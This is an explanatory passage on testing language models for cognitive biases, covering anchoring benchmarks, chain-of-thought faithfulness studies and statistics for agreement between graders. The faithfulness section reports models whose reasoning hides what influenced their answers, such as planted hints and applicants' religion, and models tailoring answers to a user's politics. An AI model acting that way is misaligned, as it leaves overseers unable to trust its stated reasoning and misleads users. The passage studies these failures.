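A fallacy is a defect in one argument, which a grader can locate in a particular sentence, while a bias is a pattern across judgements. In the software project example, suppose the model estimates 20 weeks without the colleague's guess and 27 weeks with it. Its reasoning might support 20 weeks with sound points about a simple design, and 27 weeks with equally sound points about testing and staff holidays. Neither trace contains a fallacy, yet the guess has moved the answer by seven weeks. A model can also commit fallacies without showing a bias. If it overgeneralises from bad news in one trace and from good news in the next, the two errors may cancel out.

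Some errors are called both fallacies and biases. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 205 multiple-choice questions for *Balancing Rigor and Utility*. The questions cover eight kinds of error, including the base-rate fallacy, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy as well as anchoring bias and overconfidence bias. One question asks which are more common, seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter or seven-letter words that end in "-ing". Every seven-letter word that ends in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the "-ing" words can't be more common. A model that writes "many words end in -ing, so those are more common" has committed a fallacy that a grader can mark in its written answer. If it makes the same mistake across many questions, it also has a bias.

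Zhong and colleagues read the models' reasoning by hand and recorded whether it was right separately from whether the answer was right. GPT-4 answered 33.2% of the questions correctly when it had to choose an option, and 79.0% when the prompt told it to define the relevant bias and look for it. But that prompt named the bias in the question, which users can seldom do. Zhong and colleagues also agree with Gigerenzer that some biases are useful, but their questions all have fixed answers, so a heuristic counts as correct only when it leads to the right one.

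### The paired-prompt test

Most large tests of models rely on the equivalence standard because it needs no answer key and a program can score the answers. The anchoring test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, by Malberg and colleagues, is typical. The control prompt casts the model as a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media. The model chooses an allocation from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. The treated prompt is identical except for an added question before the choice: "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?"

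The tester gives the model each prompt in a separate conversation, so that one answer can't influence the other. Models can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so it helps to ask each version several times and average the option numbers. The score is then

s = k × (mean treated answer − mean control answer) ÷ (n − 1)

where n is the number of options, which makes n − 1 the largest possible shift. The value of k is +1 if people given the treated version would move up the scale, and −1 if they would move down. A positive score therefore means that the model moved the way people do.

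Suppose the control answers average 4.2 and the treated answers average 6.7. People's answers drift up towards 87%, so k is +1, and s = (6.7 − 4.2) ÷ 10 = 0.25. Option 1 is 0%, so the averages correspond to 32% and 57% of the budget, and the question about 87% has moved the average answer by a quarter of the scale. If the question had mentioned 5% instead, k would be −1 and the same upward shift would score −0.25.

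A model whose control answers average 4.2 can't score above 0.68, because the scale stops at 11. A score of 0 means only that the average answer didn't change, so a model that always answered 50% would score 0 without using any judgement. Malberg and colleagues included a program that chose options at random, and its signed scores averaged 0. The smallest Llama model they tested also had a low average, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of cases.

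The treated prompt must also differ only in something irrelevant. The question about 87% does not fully meet this requirement, since a manager who hears it might reasonably infer that someone expects a figure near that number. The slot machine numbers that Owusu and colleagues used are more clearly irrelevant. Other tests count flipped decisions instead of using scales. Sovrano and colleagues started from 16 handwritten software dilemmas and found that decisions flipped at rates from 5.9% to 35% depending on the bias, and up to 49% on complex tasks.

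### What large tests have found

Malberg and colleagues covered 30 biases, chosen mainly by how often publications on management mention them. They wrote a pair of templates for each bias, and GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 management scenarios, which gave 30,000 tests. They checked 300 of these by hand and found 3 with flaws that could affect the result. They then tested 20 models from 2024, from Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.1 405B, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each bias appeared in at least some models. On the paper's scale, which divides the shift by the larger of the two answers, the average was 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for framing. Only two biases ran strongly against the human direction. The models preferred change where status-quo bias favors keeping things as they are, and they reversed the disposition effect, which is people's tendency to sell investments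 that have risen and keep those that have fallen.

Knipper and colleagues tested 45 models on eight biases. They wrote 220 scenario templates with psychologists, varied the details and the amount of context, and collected about 2.9 million answers. A program classed each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated. The biased share ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny open model. Because the study had no paired control prompts, these figures depend entirely on which answers the researchers counted as biased, and the therapist example shows how that judgment can be wrong. Models did worst on representativeness and framing, but it is hard to say how much of the poor result on representativeness reflects sensible use of evidence.

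Added context helped with some biases and hurt with others. Average resistance to availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind) rose from 72.2% with the barest prompts to 87.1% with detailed ones. Resistance to overattribution (blaming a person's character for what their situation explains) fell from 66.7% to 58.5% when context was first added. The paper also reports that large models reduce bias by up to 39.5%, though its abstract says "in 39.5% of cases". The number equals the gap between the best and worst models, 57.3 minus 17.8, so it should not be read as a measured effect of size alone.

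Huang and colleagues sorted biases into four families and tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on existing datasets for each:

| Family | What the test measures | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement | Shift from control to treated answer, in percentage points | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
| Information processing | Choices that depend on the order of presentation | 30.0% | 56.0% | 66.0% |
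| Social | Correct answers to ambiguous questions about people | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Response | Choices of the first option listed (36.8% by chance) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

No model did best throughout. Qwen had the smallest shift in judgement but was the most affected by order. Instructions meant to reduce bias worked well against the preference for the first option but slightly lowered accuracy on judgement.

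The judgement tests, which come from Malberg and colleagues, fit poorly with the definition in *CogBias* because no one can compute the correct answer to a question such as what share of a budget to spend on social media. Huang and colleagues count an answer as accurate when it matches the model's own control answer, so in practice they use the equivalence standard. That is a reasonable choice, but a model can match its control answer even when both answers are foolish.

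### Does longer reasoning help?

If biases come from hasty judgement, a model that reasons for longer should show fewer of them. Knipper and colleagues found some support for this. The reasoning model QwQ-32B resisted framing in 81.8% of cases, compared with 60.2% for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. But some of their framing questions can be answered with arithmetic. In one example, a model must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and another with an 83% success rate, which it can do by converting the first figure to 89% survival.

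Kraishan (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*. The test covered 30 items from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases, and seven models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3. Kraishan tested reasoning limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens where the model supported them, and asked each version of each item ten times, for 12,350 calls in all.

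The limits didn't work as intended. Claude stayed within them but averaged only 620 tokens at the highest one. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens at every setting above zero. Reasoning couldn't be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and they often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used.

No model's bias shrank reliably as its reasoning grew longer. Across the four families, the reasoning models shifted slightly more than their ordinary counterparts, by 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, but this difference could be chance (p = .157, so a gap at least this large would appear about 16% of the time if there were no real difference). Claude is the most informative case because the same model ran with anything from no reasoning to about 800 tokens, and its bias stayed flat. This counts against the idea that models anchor because they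 stop adjusting too soon, at least over that range. It doesn't rule out an effect of much longer reasoning, since the highest average for any item was about 3,400 tokens.

Kraishan also tried adding an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five anchoring items, but the result missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .057). That threshold is hard to reach with only five items. The simplest test, which counts how many items moved in the right direction, gives p = .063 even when all five do. The effect was also small. The instruction may be an easy precaution, but it lowered average anchoring by only 0.015 from 0.163, less than a tenth.

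### When the shift runs the other way

Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that Kraishan found in the human direction:

| Bias | What changes between the two versions | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | The prompt first asks about a particular number | +0.163 |
| Framing | A percentage appears in positive or negative terms | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | A certain gain and a gamble swap places | −0.586 |
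| Confirmation | The model has or has not already made its decision | −0.139 |
| Escalation of commitment | A past decision was the model's own or someone else's | −0.070 |
| Availability | The prompt adds a recent example of the outcome | −0.035 |

With five items per bias, only the results for anchoring and framing were statistically reliable. Loss aversion had the largest average, but its results varied so much between items that the true value could be close to zero.

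A negative score counts as a bias if the standard is that wording should not matter. By that standard, a model that rates a plan lower when it is described as "90% succeed" than as "10% fail" is as biased as a person who does the opposite. Kraishan takes this view and reports both the size and direction of each shift. An auditor who checks only for human-like errors would miss the reversed bias. It is still useful to record whether a shift matches the human direction, because a correction designed for human-like framing would make a reversed effect worse.

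The same reasoning fails for loss aversion. In that test, the model chooses between a certain gain and a gamble with a higher average payout, and the two versions differ only in which option is at which end of the scale. A model that firmly prefers the gamble picks opposite ends and scores −1, although nothing irrelevant has influenced it. Kraishan notes that a model maximising its average payout would produce this result. By that standard, the model has made no error. The availability test is doubtful for another reason, because a recent example of an outcome can be evidence that the outcome is likely.

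The signs of the scores also need checking. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treated answer from the control answer and multiply by k. Kraishan subtracts the control answer from the treated one and multiplies by what the paper describes as the benchmark's k. If k carried over unchanged, a human-like framing effect would come out negative. Kraishan states that positive scores always mean the human direction, so the code may correct for this, but the published formula doesn't show how. All seven models leaned the same way on framing, which could reflect either a real reversal or a wrong sign. Kraishan has released the data and code, so others can check this. The finding about longer reasoning doesn't depend on the sign, because a wrong sign wouldn't change the size of a shift.

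## Does the written reasoning reveal the bias behind the answer?

A paired-prompt test can show, without anyone reading the reasoning, that an irrelevant number changed a model's answer. Many researchers instead infer from the reasoning what influenced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on models that write out their reasoning. In 217 of them, a central claim depended on the written reasoning being a true account of what the model had computed.

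Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful if it identifies all the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. It doesn't have to record every internal calculation. Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt falsely hints that they add up to 32. If the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, a grader will notice the wrong sum but may blame carelessness.

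A faithful trace can still contain a poor argument, such as "I picked B because the last five answers were B".

### Four combinations

In the software project example, the model estimates 20 weeks without the colleague's guess. When the prompt adds a guess of 30 weeks, there are four possible results:

| Case | Estimate with the guess | Content of the trace | What a grader can tell from the trace |
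| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased answer, visible bias | 27 weeks | "My colleague said 30, so I'll come down a little from there" | The model cites the guess, but its effect is unknown |
| Biased answer, clean text | 27 weeks | Good points about testing and staff holidays | Nothing looks wrong |
| Sound answer, flawed text | 20 weeks | "This firm's projects are always late" | One inference is bad, but its effect is unknown |
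| Both sound | 20 weeks | Good points about a simple design | Nothing looks wrong |

When the written reasoning shows no bias, a grader who reads only that text can't tell whether the answer is biased. Visible bias in the reasoning suggests that the answer is biased too, but a paired-prompt test is needed to confirm this.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found that religion biased a model's loan decisions even though its written reasoning rarely mentioned religion. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one version, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either argument might satisfy a grader who saw it alone. Over 2,500 pairs, the model approved applicants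 from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Chance could explain a single flip, but it should produce about as many flips in each direction. Flips in favour of the minority religion outnumbered flips against it by about 90.

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) reports something similar for gender bias. Three annotators labelled 257 traces and found that logical coherence was about equally common whichever type of answer the model gave. Some coherent traces led to biased answers.

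A right answer can also come with flawed reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), physicists and language models checked 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a reasoning error, but only two of those errors undermined the argument for the answer. The others were in side remarks or abandoned ideas, or were slips that the model corrected or that didn't affect the result. In one of the two serious cases, the model had to predict whether a mute on a violin's bridge would raise or lower a resonance frequency. It argued that the amplitude would fall and answered "down", which was right only because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency. A grader who knows the physics can find this error by reading the solution, but not by checking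 only the answer.

Sometimes the written reasoning is visibly incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a trace in which the model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 a few lines later without mentioning the change. The 13 must have come from something other than the written steps.

The trace and the answer can also disagree. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked Qwen3-32B multiple-choice questions, then challenged its answers up to eight times without offering new evidence. When the model first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its trace still supported the right answer about half the time (50.7% on one set of questions and 50.0% on another). In one case, after being asked "Are you sure?", the model concluded in its trace that the answer was C but answered D. A grader would miss this mismatch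 by scoring only the trace, without comparing its conclusion with the answer.

### Planted hints

Researchers measure how often models leave out what influenced them by planting a cue in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the explanations gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers but never mentioned the position.

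In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an expert's supposed opinion and an answer key in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that included it, so a long trace can still be incomplete.

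Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 newer or comparable open-weight models, using 498 questions. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the wrong option that the hint favoured, which happened 10,276 times. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The disclosure rate also varied by hint, at 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for those presented as a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% for those presented as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. The traces were therefore least informative about deference and consistency, which are closer to ordinary cognitive biases than using a stolen answer key is.

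These figures do not show that models have become more open since 2025. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier 39%, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of disclosure, and the hosted model may have changed. A different grading method, which combined keyword rules and a panel of three LLM judges, raised the overall rate on the same cases to 82.6%. It also moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place (68.3%) to first (98.9%).

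A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of thinking sections but only 28.6% of final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Keyword searches are crude, but with a gap this large, a grader who can read only the final response will miss most disclosures.

Models that act as agents may pick up cues from emails or documents rather than the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 open-weight models, many of them from 2026. In one scenario, the model received a cue about the user's political leaning before discussing a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and it was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the leaning.

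The model had to state in its trace that it intended to tailor its answer to the cue; mentioning the cue was not enough. All 15 models did this less often when the cue came through a tool, and also when they had to infer the user's preference. A second LLM judge gave higher rates for every model but found the same main patterns. Some answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence, since each topic had only two sides. Gema and colleagues reduced this risk by including only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the cue.

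Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any readable account of a model's computation must omit a lot. They found that replacing traces that omitted the hint with three dots often changed the answer, so the text was affecting the answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces sampled for the same question mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, but below 50% for the other two models. For hints in metadata or visual markers, sampling more traces hardly raised the chance of a mention.

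Their objection is a good reason not to dismiss a trace as irrelevant to the answer, but it does little to help someone who grades one trace per question. If each trace independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention it about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a grader who read only one would find no mention of it 87% of the time.

### When the model already favours an answer

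No one has to plant a cue if the model starts out favouring an answer. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief. They estimated a model's belief from the probabilities it assigned to each option when it answered without reasoning. They then separated the writing of the reasoning from its use:

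P(R, A | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

Here Q is the question, B is the prior belief, R is the written reasoning and A is the answer. The first factor on the right is the probability of writing that reasoning, and the second is the probability of choosing that answer after writing it. The prior belief can affect either probability. Wan and colleagues had four stronger models judge which answer each reasoning trace supported, and took the majority vote.

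Their most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When the model began with a strong belief, it wrote shorter reasoning traces that explained the favoured answer more and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives. These traces also supported the initial answer more often. The qualities of the trace had less effect on the model's final answer when its initial belief was strong.

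In another experiment, Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B each received reasoning traces from the other that supported an answer the recipient had not initially favoured. Across two sets of questions, they followed the trace in 38% to 51% of cases when their own belief was strong, and in 57% to 83% when it was weak.

Under probability theory, a strong belief should sometimes withstand a new argument, so keeping an answer is not in itself an error. But Mistral's confident answers tended to stay the same after it reasoned, even when they were wrong. The models were small and made a single pass through each question, so the results may not apply to models that write long traces and revise them. A grader can look for one-sided reasoning, but this may not indicate bias, since an easy question may need only a short argument for the obvious answer.

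The length of a reasoning trace can be a sign of bias. Lee and Lai gave reasoning models a version of the Implicit Association Test in *Implicit bias-like patterns in reasoning models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and described in Lai's *When AI Hesitates* (2026). People taking the test sort words or images into paired categories, and they are slower when the pairings go against common stereotypes. The models likewise used more reasoning tokens for information that defied stereotypes. Evaluators could use this measure even when they can't read the reasoning, as long as they can count its tokens, but extra tokens don't show that any answer was biased.

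### Bias at each stage of a search

When a model gathers its own evidence, its final argument may fairly summarize the results of a one-sided search. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) recorded what 10 models searched for, which documents the search returned, which ones they opened, and how they answered. The questions were about fictional people and events, so the models could not rely on memory.

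To test for confirmation bias, they added a user's wrong suggestion to the question, along with a request to check it. The table shows how much this lowered three rates, in percentage points, for four of the models:

| Model | Correct answers | Searches that returned contrary evidence | Contrary evidence opened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
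| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

Luna often failed to find the contrary evidence. Qwen usually found it but opened it less often, while GLM-5 opened it about as often as before and still made more mistakes. Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. A grader who read only the final answers would have trouble telling these failures apart, and Luna's answer might fit everything it had found. The models could have been trusting the user or trying to please them, so the cause may not be confirmation bias in the strict sense. Luna's searches also tended to repeat the suggested name, which steered the keyword search towards documents that supported it.

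Telling models to look for evidence against the leading answer had mixed results. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened contrary evidence only 1.5 points more often. MiniMax M2.5 opened such evidence 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

To test for anchoring, Xiao and Yu swapped the order of two documents on the first page of results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Nine models showed a detectable effect, adopting the wrong answer 7.6 to 66 points more often when the document supporting it came first. The result for Claude Fable 5 was uncertain because of missing responses. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect of order. That comparison also removed the need to search and open documents, so it doesn't isolate the cause of the difference.

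When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the runs where it didn't open the right document and in none of the 58 runs where it did. MiniMax adopted the wrong answer in 66% of runs even after opening the right document. Getting Opus 5 to read more might prevent this error, but it would do little for MiniMax.

The sunk-cost test began with a record of ten searches down a dead end. Qwen3-Next later switched to a productive line of search in 23.5% of runs, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral searches and 100% with no record. Seven other models showed smaller effects of 3.6 to 17.4 points relative to the neutral record, and MiniMax showed none. Describing the earlier work as the model's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. People's sunk-cost errors often involve a sense of responsibility for past decisions, so the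 models may just have been continuing the pattern in the record.

### Grading the text and testing the answer

A score based on the written reasoning measures the quality of the stated argument. This helps anyone who has to check or rely on the argument, but it doesn't establish what caused the answer. Recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the text is even weaker evidence of the cause.

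A claim about what influenced the answer also needs a paired-prompt test. Arcuschin and colleagues first test whether a feature shifts decisions, then check whether the model cites that feature when its decision flips. Graders can also read the paired traces side by side. Each loan decision came with a plausible argument, but comparing the arguments shows that the model treated the same debt ratio as decisive in one case and tolerable in the other.

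The paired test can also miss biases, because it covers only the features someone thought to vary. An evaluator should therefore report both its result and the grade for the argument.

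## How is agreement between graders measured?

A grade is of little use if another careful grader, given the same trace and rubric, would have chosen a different one. To check for this, evaluators have two or more graders label the same traces separately, then measure how closely the labels match, which is called inter-rater reliability. The simplest measure is the percentage of traces on which the graders agree, but it can be high even when they rarely find the same errors.

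Suppose two graders, Anna and Ben, each read 100 traces and flag those that contain a hasty generalisation. The table shows possible results for a set of traces in which such errors are rare and a set in which they are common:

| | Rare errors | Common errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both flag the trace | 2 | 46 |
| Neither flags it | 90 | 46 |
| Only Anna flags it | 4 | 4 |
| Only Ben flags it | 4 | 4 |

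Anna and Ben agree on 92% of the traces in both sets. But in the set where errors are rare, 90 of their 92 agreements are on traces that neither of them flagged. They each flagged six traces, with only two in common. A grader who flagged nothing would agree with Anna on 94 traces, two more than Ben did.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to account for chance agreement. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each grader flagged the same share of traces but chose them independently of the other grader.

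In the rare-error set, Anna and Ben each flag 6% of traces. If their choices were unrelated, both would flag a trace 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of the time, and both would pass it 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 0.8872, which leaves only 0.1128 between chance and perfect agreement. Kappa is the fraction of that gap that the graders closed:

κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.29

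In the common-error set, each grader flags half the traces, so the expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.84. The lazy grader, who flags nothing, agrees with Anna on 94% of traces, but that is the same as the agreement expected by chance, so their kappa is 0.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest that kappa is often easier to understand in terms of disagreements. Anna and Ben disagree on 8 traces in each set. In the set where errors are rare, unrelated labels would produce about 11.3 disagreements, so the graders disagree 71% as often as expected by chance. In the set where errors are common, unrelated labels would produce 50 disagreements, so the graders disagree only 16% as often as expected by chance.

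A single trace can also change kappa a lot when there are so few errors. Kappa would have been 0.39 instead of 0.29 if Anna and Ben had both flagged one of the traces they both passed, and 0.16 if they had both passed one of the traces they both flagged. Vanbelle and colleagues complain that agreement studies seldom report confidence intervals, which would show this uncertainty.

### Which figure to trust when errors are rare

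Kappa can change a lot with the share of traces that are faulty, even when the graders' skill stays the same. Suppose two graders each label 95% of faulty traces and 95% of sound ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 90.5% of traces whatever that share is, but their kappa will be 0.81 if half the traces are faulty and 0.25 if only 2% are.

Some statisticians see this as a defect in kappa. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. Both say yes for 118, one rater alone says no for 5, and the other alone says no for 2. They agree 94.4% of the time, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this the opposite of what intuition suggests.

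Gwet's alternative, AC1, assumes that raters guess on some items and know the answer on the rest. Two raters agree half the time when at least one is guessing. Nobody can observe how often that happens, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels are split, as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items flagged. For Anna and Ben's rare errors, this is 4 × 0.06 × 0.94, or about 0.23. Half of that, 0.1128, is the agreement expected by chance, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) ÷ (1 − 0.1128), or about 0.91.

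Another alternative, the prevalence-adjusted kappa, sets expected agreement at 0.5, as if each grader had tossed a fair coin. It only rescales the raw percentage, so 92% agreement always gives 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1 subtracts the rate at which unrelated raters would disagree. In the rare-error set, that rate is 0.1128, whereas kappa subtracts the rate at which they would agree, 0.8872. For a given level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as errors get rarer, even though high agreement is then easier to reach by chance. In one of their examples, two raters each say yes to 90% of items but never say no to the same item, which is the most they can disagree at those rates. Their AC1 is 0.76, while their kappa is −0.11. If Anna and Ben each flagged 6% of traces at random, their AC1 would be about 0.87.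 The lazy grader's AC1 with Anna would be 0.94, higher than Ben's 0.91.

The best evidence for AC1 comes from an experiment with known right answers. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen, then grouped their ratings into 384 sessions of 100 pairs. Because the researchers had set the lengths, they could estimate how much agreement came from guessing and subtract it to get the true reliability. Raw agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability, AC1 explained 72%, and kappa explained 31%. In the most lopsided sessions, where answers split 99 to 1, true reliability averaged 0.56, while AC1 averaged 0.62 and kappa 0.04.

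But this measure gives raters full credit for recognising the common answer, which is easy when nearly every item has it. Guessing also explains errors about bar lengths better than disagreements about fallacies, because two graders may both be confident and still differ over what "always" means, as in the software estimate.

The right measure depends on what the labels are for. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of answers were equivalent. They agreed on 92.0% of the pairs, and the paper reports an AC1 of 0.918 and a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.840, but no Cohen's kappa. Of the 184 agreements, 183 were pairs that both annotators called equivalent. They agreed on only one of the other 17 pairs, which at least one of them did not call equivalent. This hardly matters if the aim is to confirm that most of the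 pairs are equivalent, but it does if the aim is to find the exceptions, because the annotators couldn't reliably pick out the same ones.

Evaluators who grade reasoning usually do want to find the few traces that contain errors. When 2% of traces contain an error, the two graders who are right 95% of the time each flag about 6.8% of traces, and only 28% of those flags are right. The graders' accuracy hasn't changed, but their flags are much less reliable than when errors are common, and the low kappa reflects that. An evaluator who knows the graders' error rates can correct a total for false flags, but can't tell which flags are false.

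A more direct measure for this purpose is positive agreement, which ignores the traces that nobody flagged. It is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both graders:

| Measure | Rare errors | Common errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Positive agreement | 0.33 | 0.92 |

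A flag picked at random from Anna's and Ben's flags in the rare-error set has a one-in-three chance of being on a trace that the other grader also flagged. Positive agreement does not correct for chance, so two graders who each flag 90% of traces at random would score about 0.90. Positive agreement is best reported alongside kappa and the four counts, from which readers can calculate any of the other measures.

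### Scales, scores and marked passages

All of these measures treat every disagreement as total. But if graders rate an argument from 1 to 5, a 4 and a 5 are closer than a 1 and a 5, and weighted kappa takes this into account. With the common quadratic weights, a gap of four points counts as a full disagreement, a gap of two as a quarter, and a gap of one as a sixteenth. Cicchetti and Fleiss ran simulations in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa* and, based on the results, recommend weighted kappa for ordered scales. They found that it needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the size of the scale. In *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, two evaluators gave identical scores to 91.0% of model answers and were never more than one point apart. Plain kappa was 0.804 and weighted kappa 0.827.

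Krippendorff's alpha suits projects that have more than two graders, or where some graders labelled only some of the traces. It also works with categories, ordered scales and numbers. It has the same problem as kappa with rare errors, because it estimates chance agreement in nearly the same way. For Anna and Ben's rare errors, alpha is also 0.29.

For numerical scores, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation. It divides the variation in scores into differences between traces, differences between graders in how harshly they mark, and whatever is left over:

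ICC = trace variance ÷ (trace variance + grader variance + leftover variance)

Suppose Anna scores three traces 40, 55 and 70 out of 100, and Ben scores them 50, 65 and 80. Ben scores every trace 10 points higher than Anna, so they agree exactly on the differences between traces. The variance between traces is 225, the variance between graders is 50, and there is no residual variance, so the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement is 225 ÷ 275, or 0.82. The version for consistency leaves out the grader variance and gives 1. Absolute agreement matters if a trace must score 60 to pass, but consistency is enough if the scores are only used to rank traces that the same graders marked.

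The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the traces differ. If Anna had scored them 54, 55 and 56, and Ben 64, 65 and 66, the gap between the graders would still be 10 points, but the absolute-agreement figure would fall to 0.02. A low value may therefore mean that the traces were similar in quality.

Some graders mark passages within a trace instead of labelling the whole trace. Anna might mark "this firm's projects are always late" while Ben marks the entire sentence, including the two late projects. They have probably seen the same fault, but kappa has no natural way to count partial overlap or the passages that neither of them marked. Gamma, which Yann Mathet and colleagues introduced in 2015, pairs up the graders' passages in the way that fits best. It then adds up the differences in position and label, plus a penalty for each unpaired passage, and compares the total with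 what randomly placed passages would produce. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Papers often describe these numbers in words. The most common scale comes from Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. Other scales use different cutoffs. On one that is popular for intraclass correlations, 0.55 is "fair" and anything above 0.75 is "excellent".

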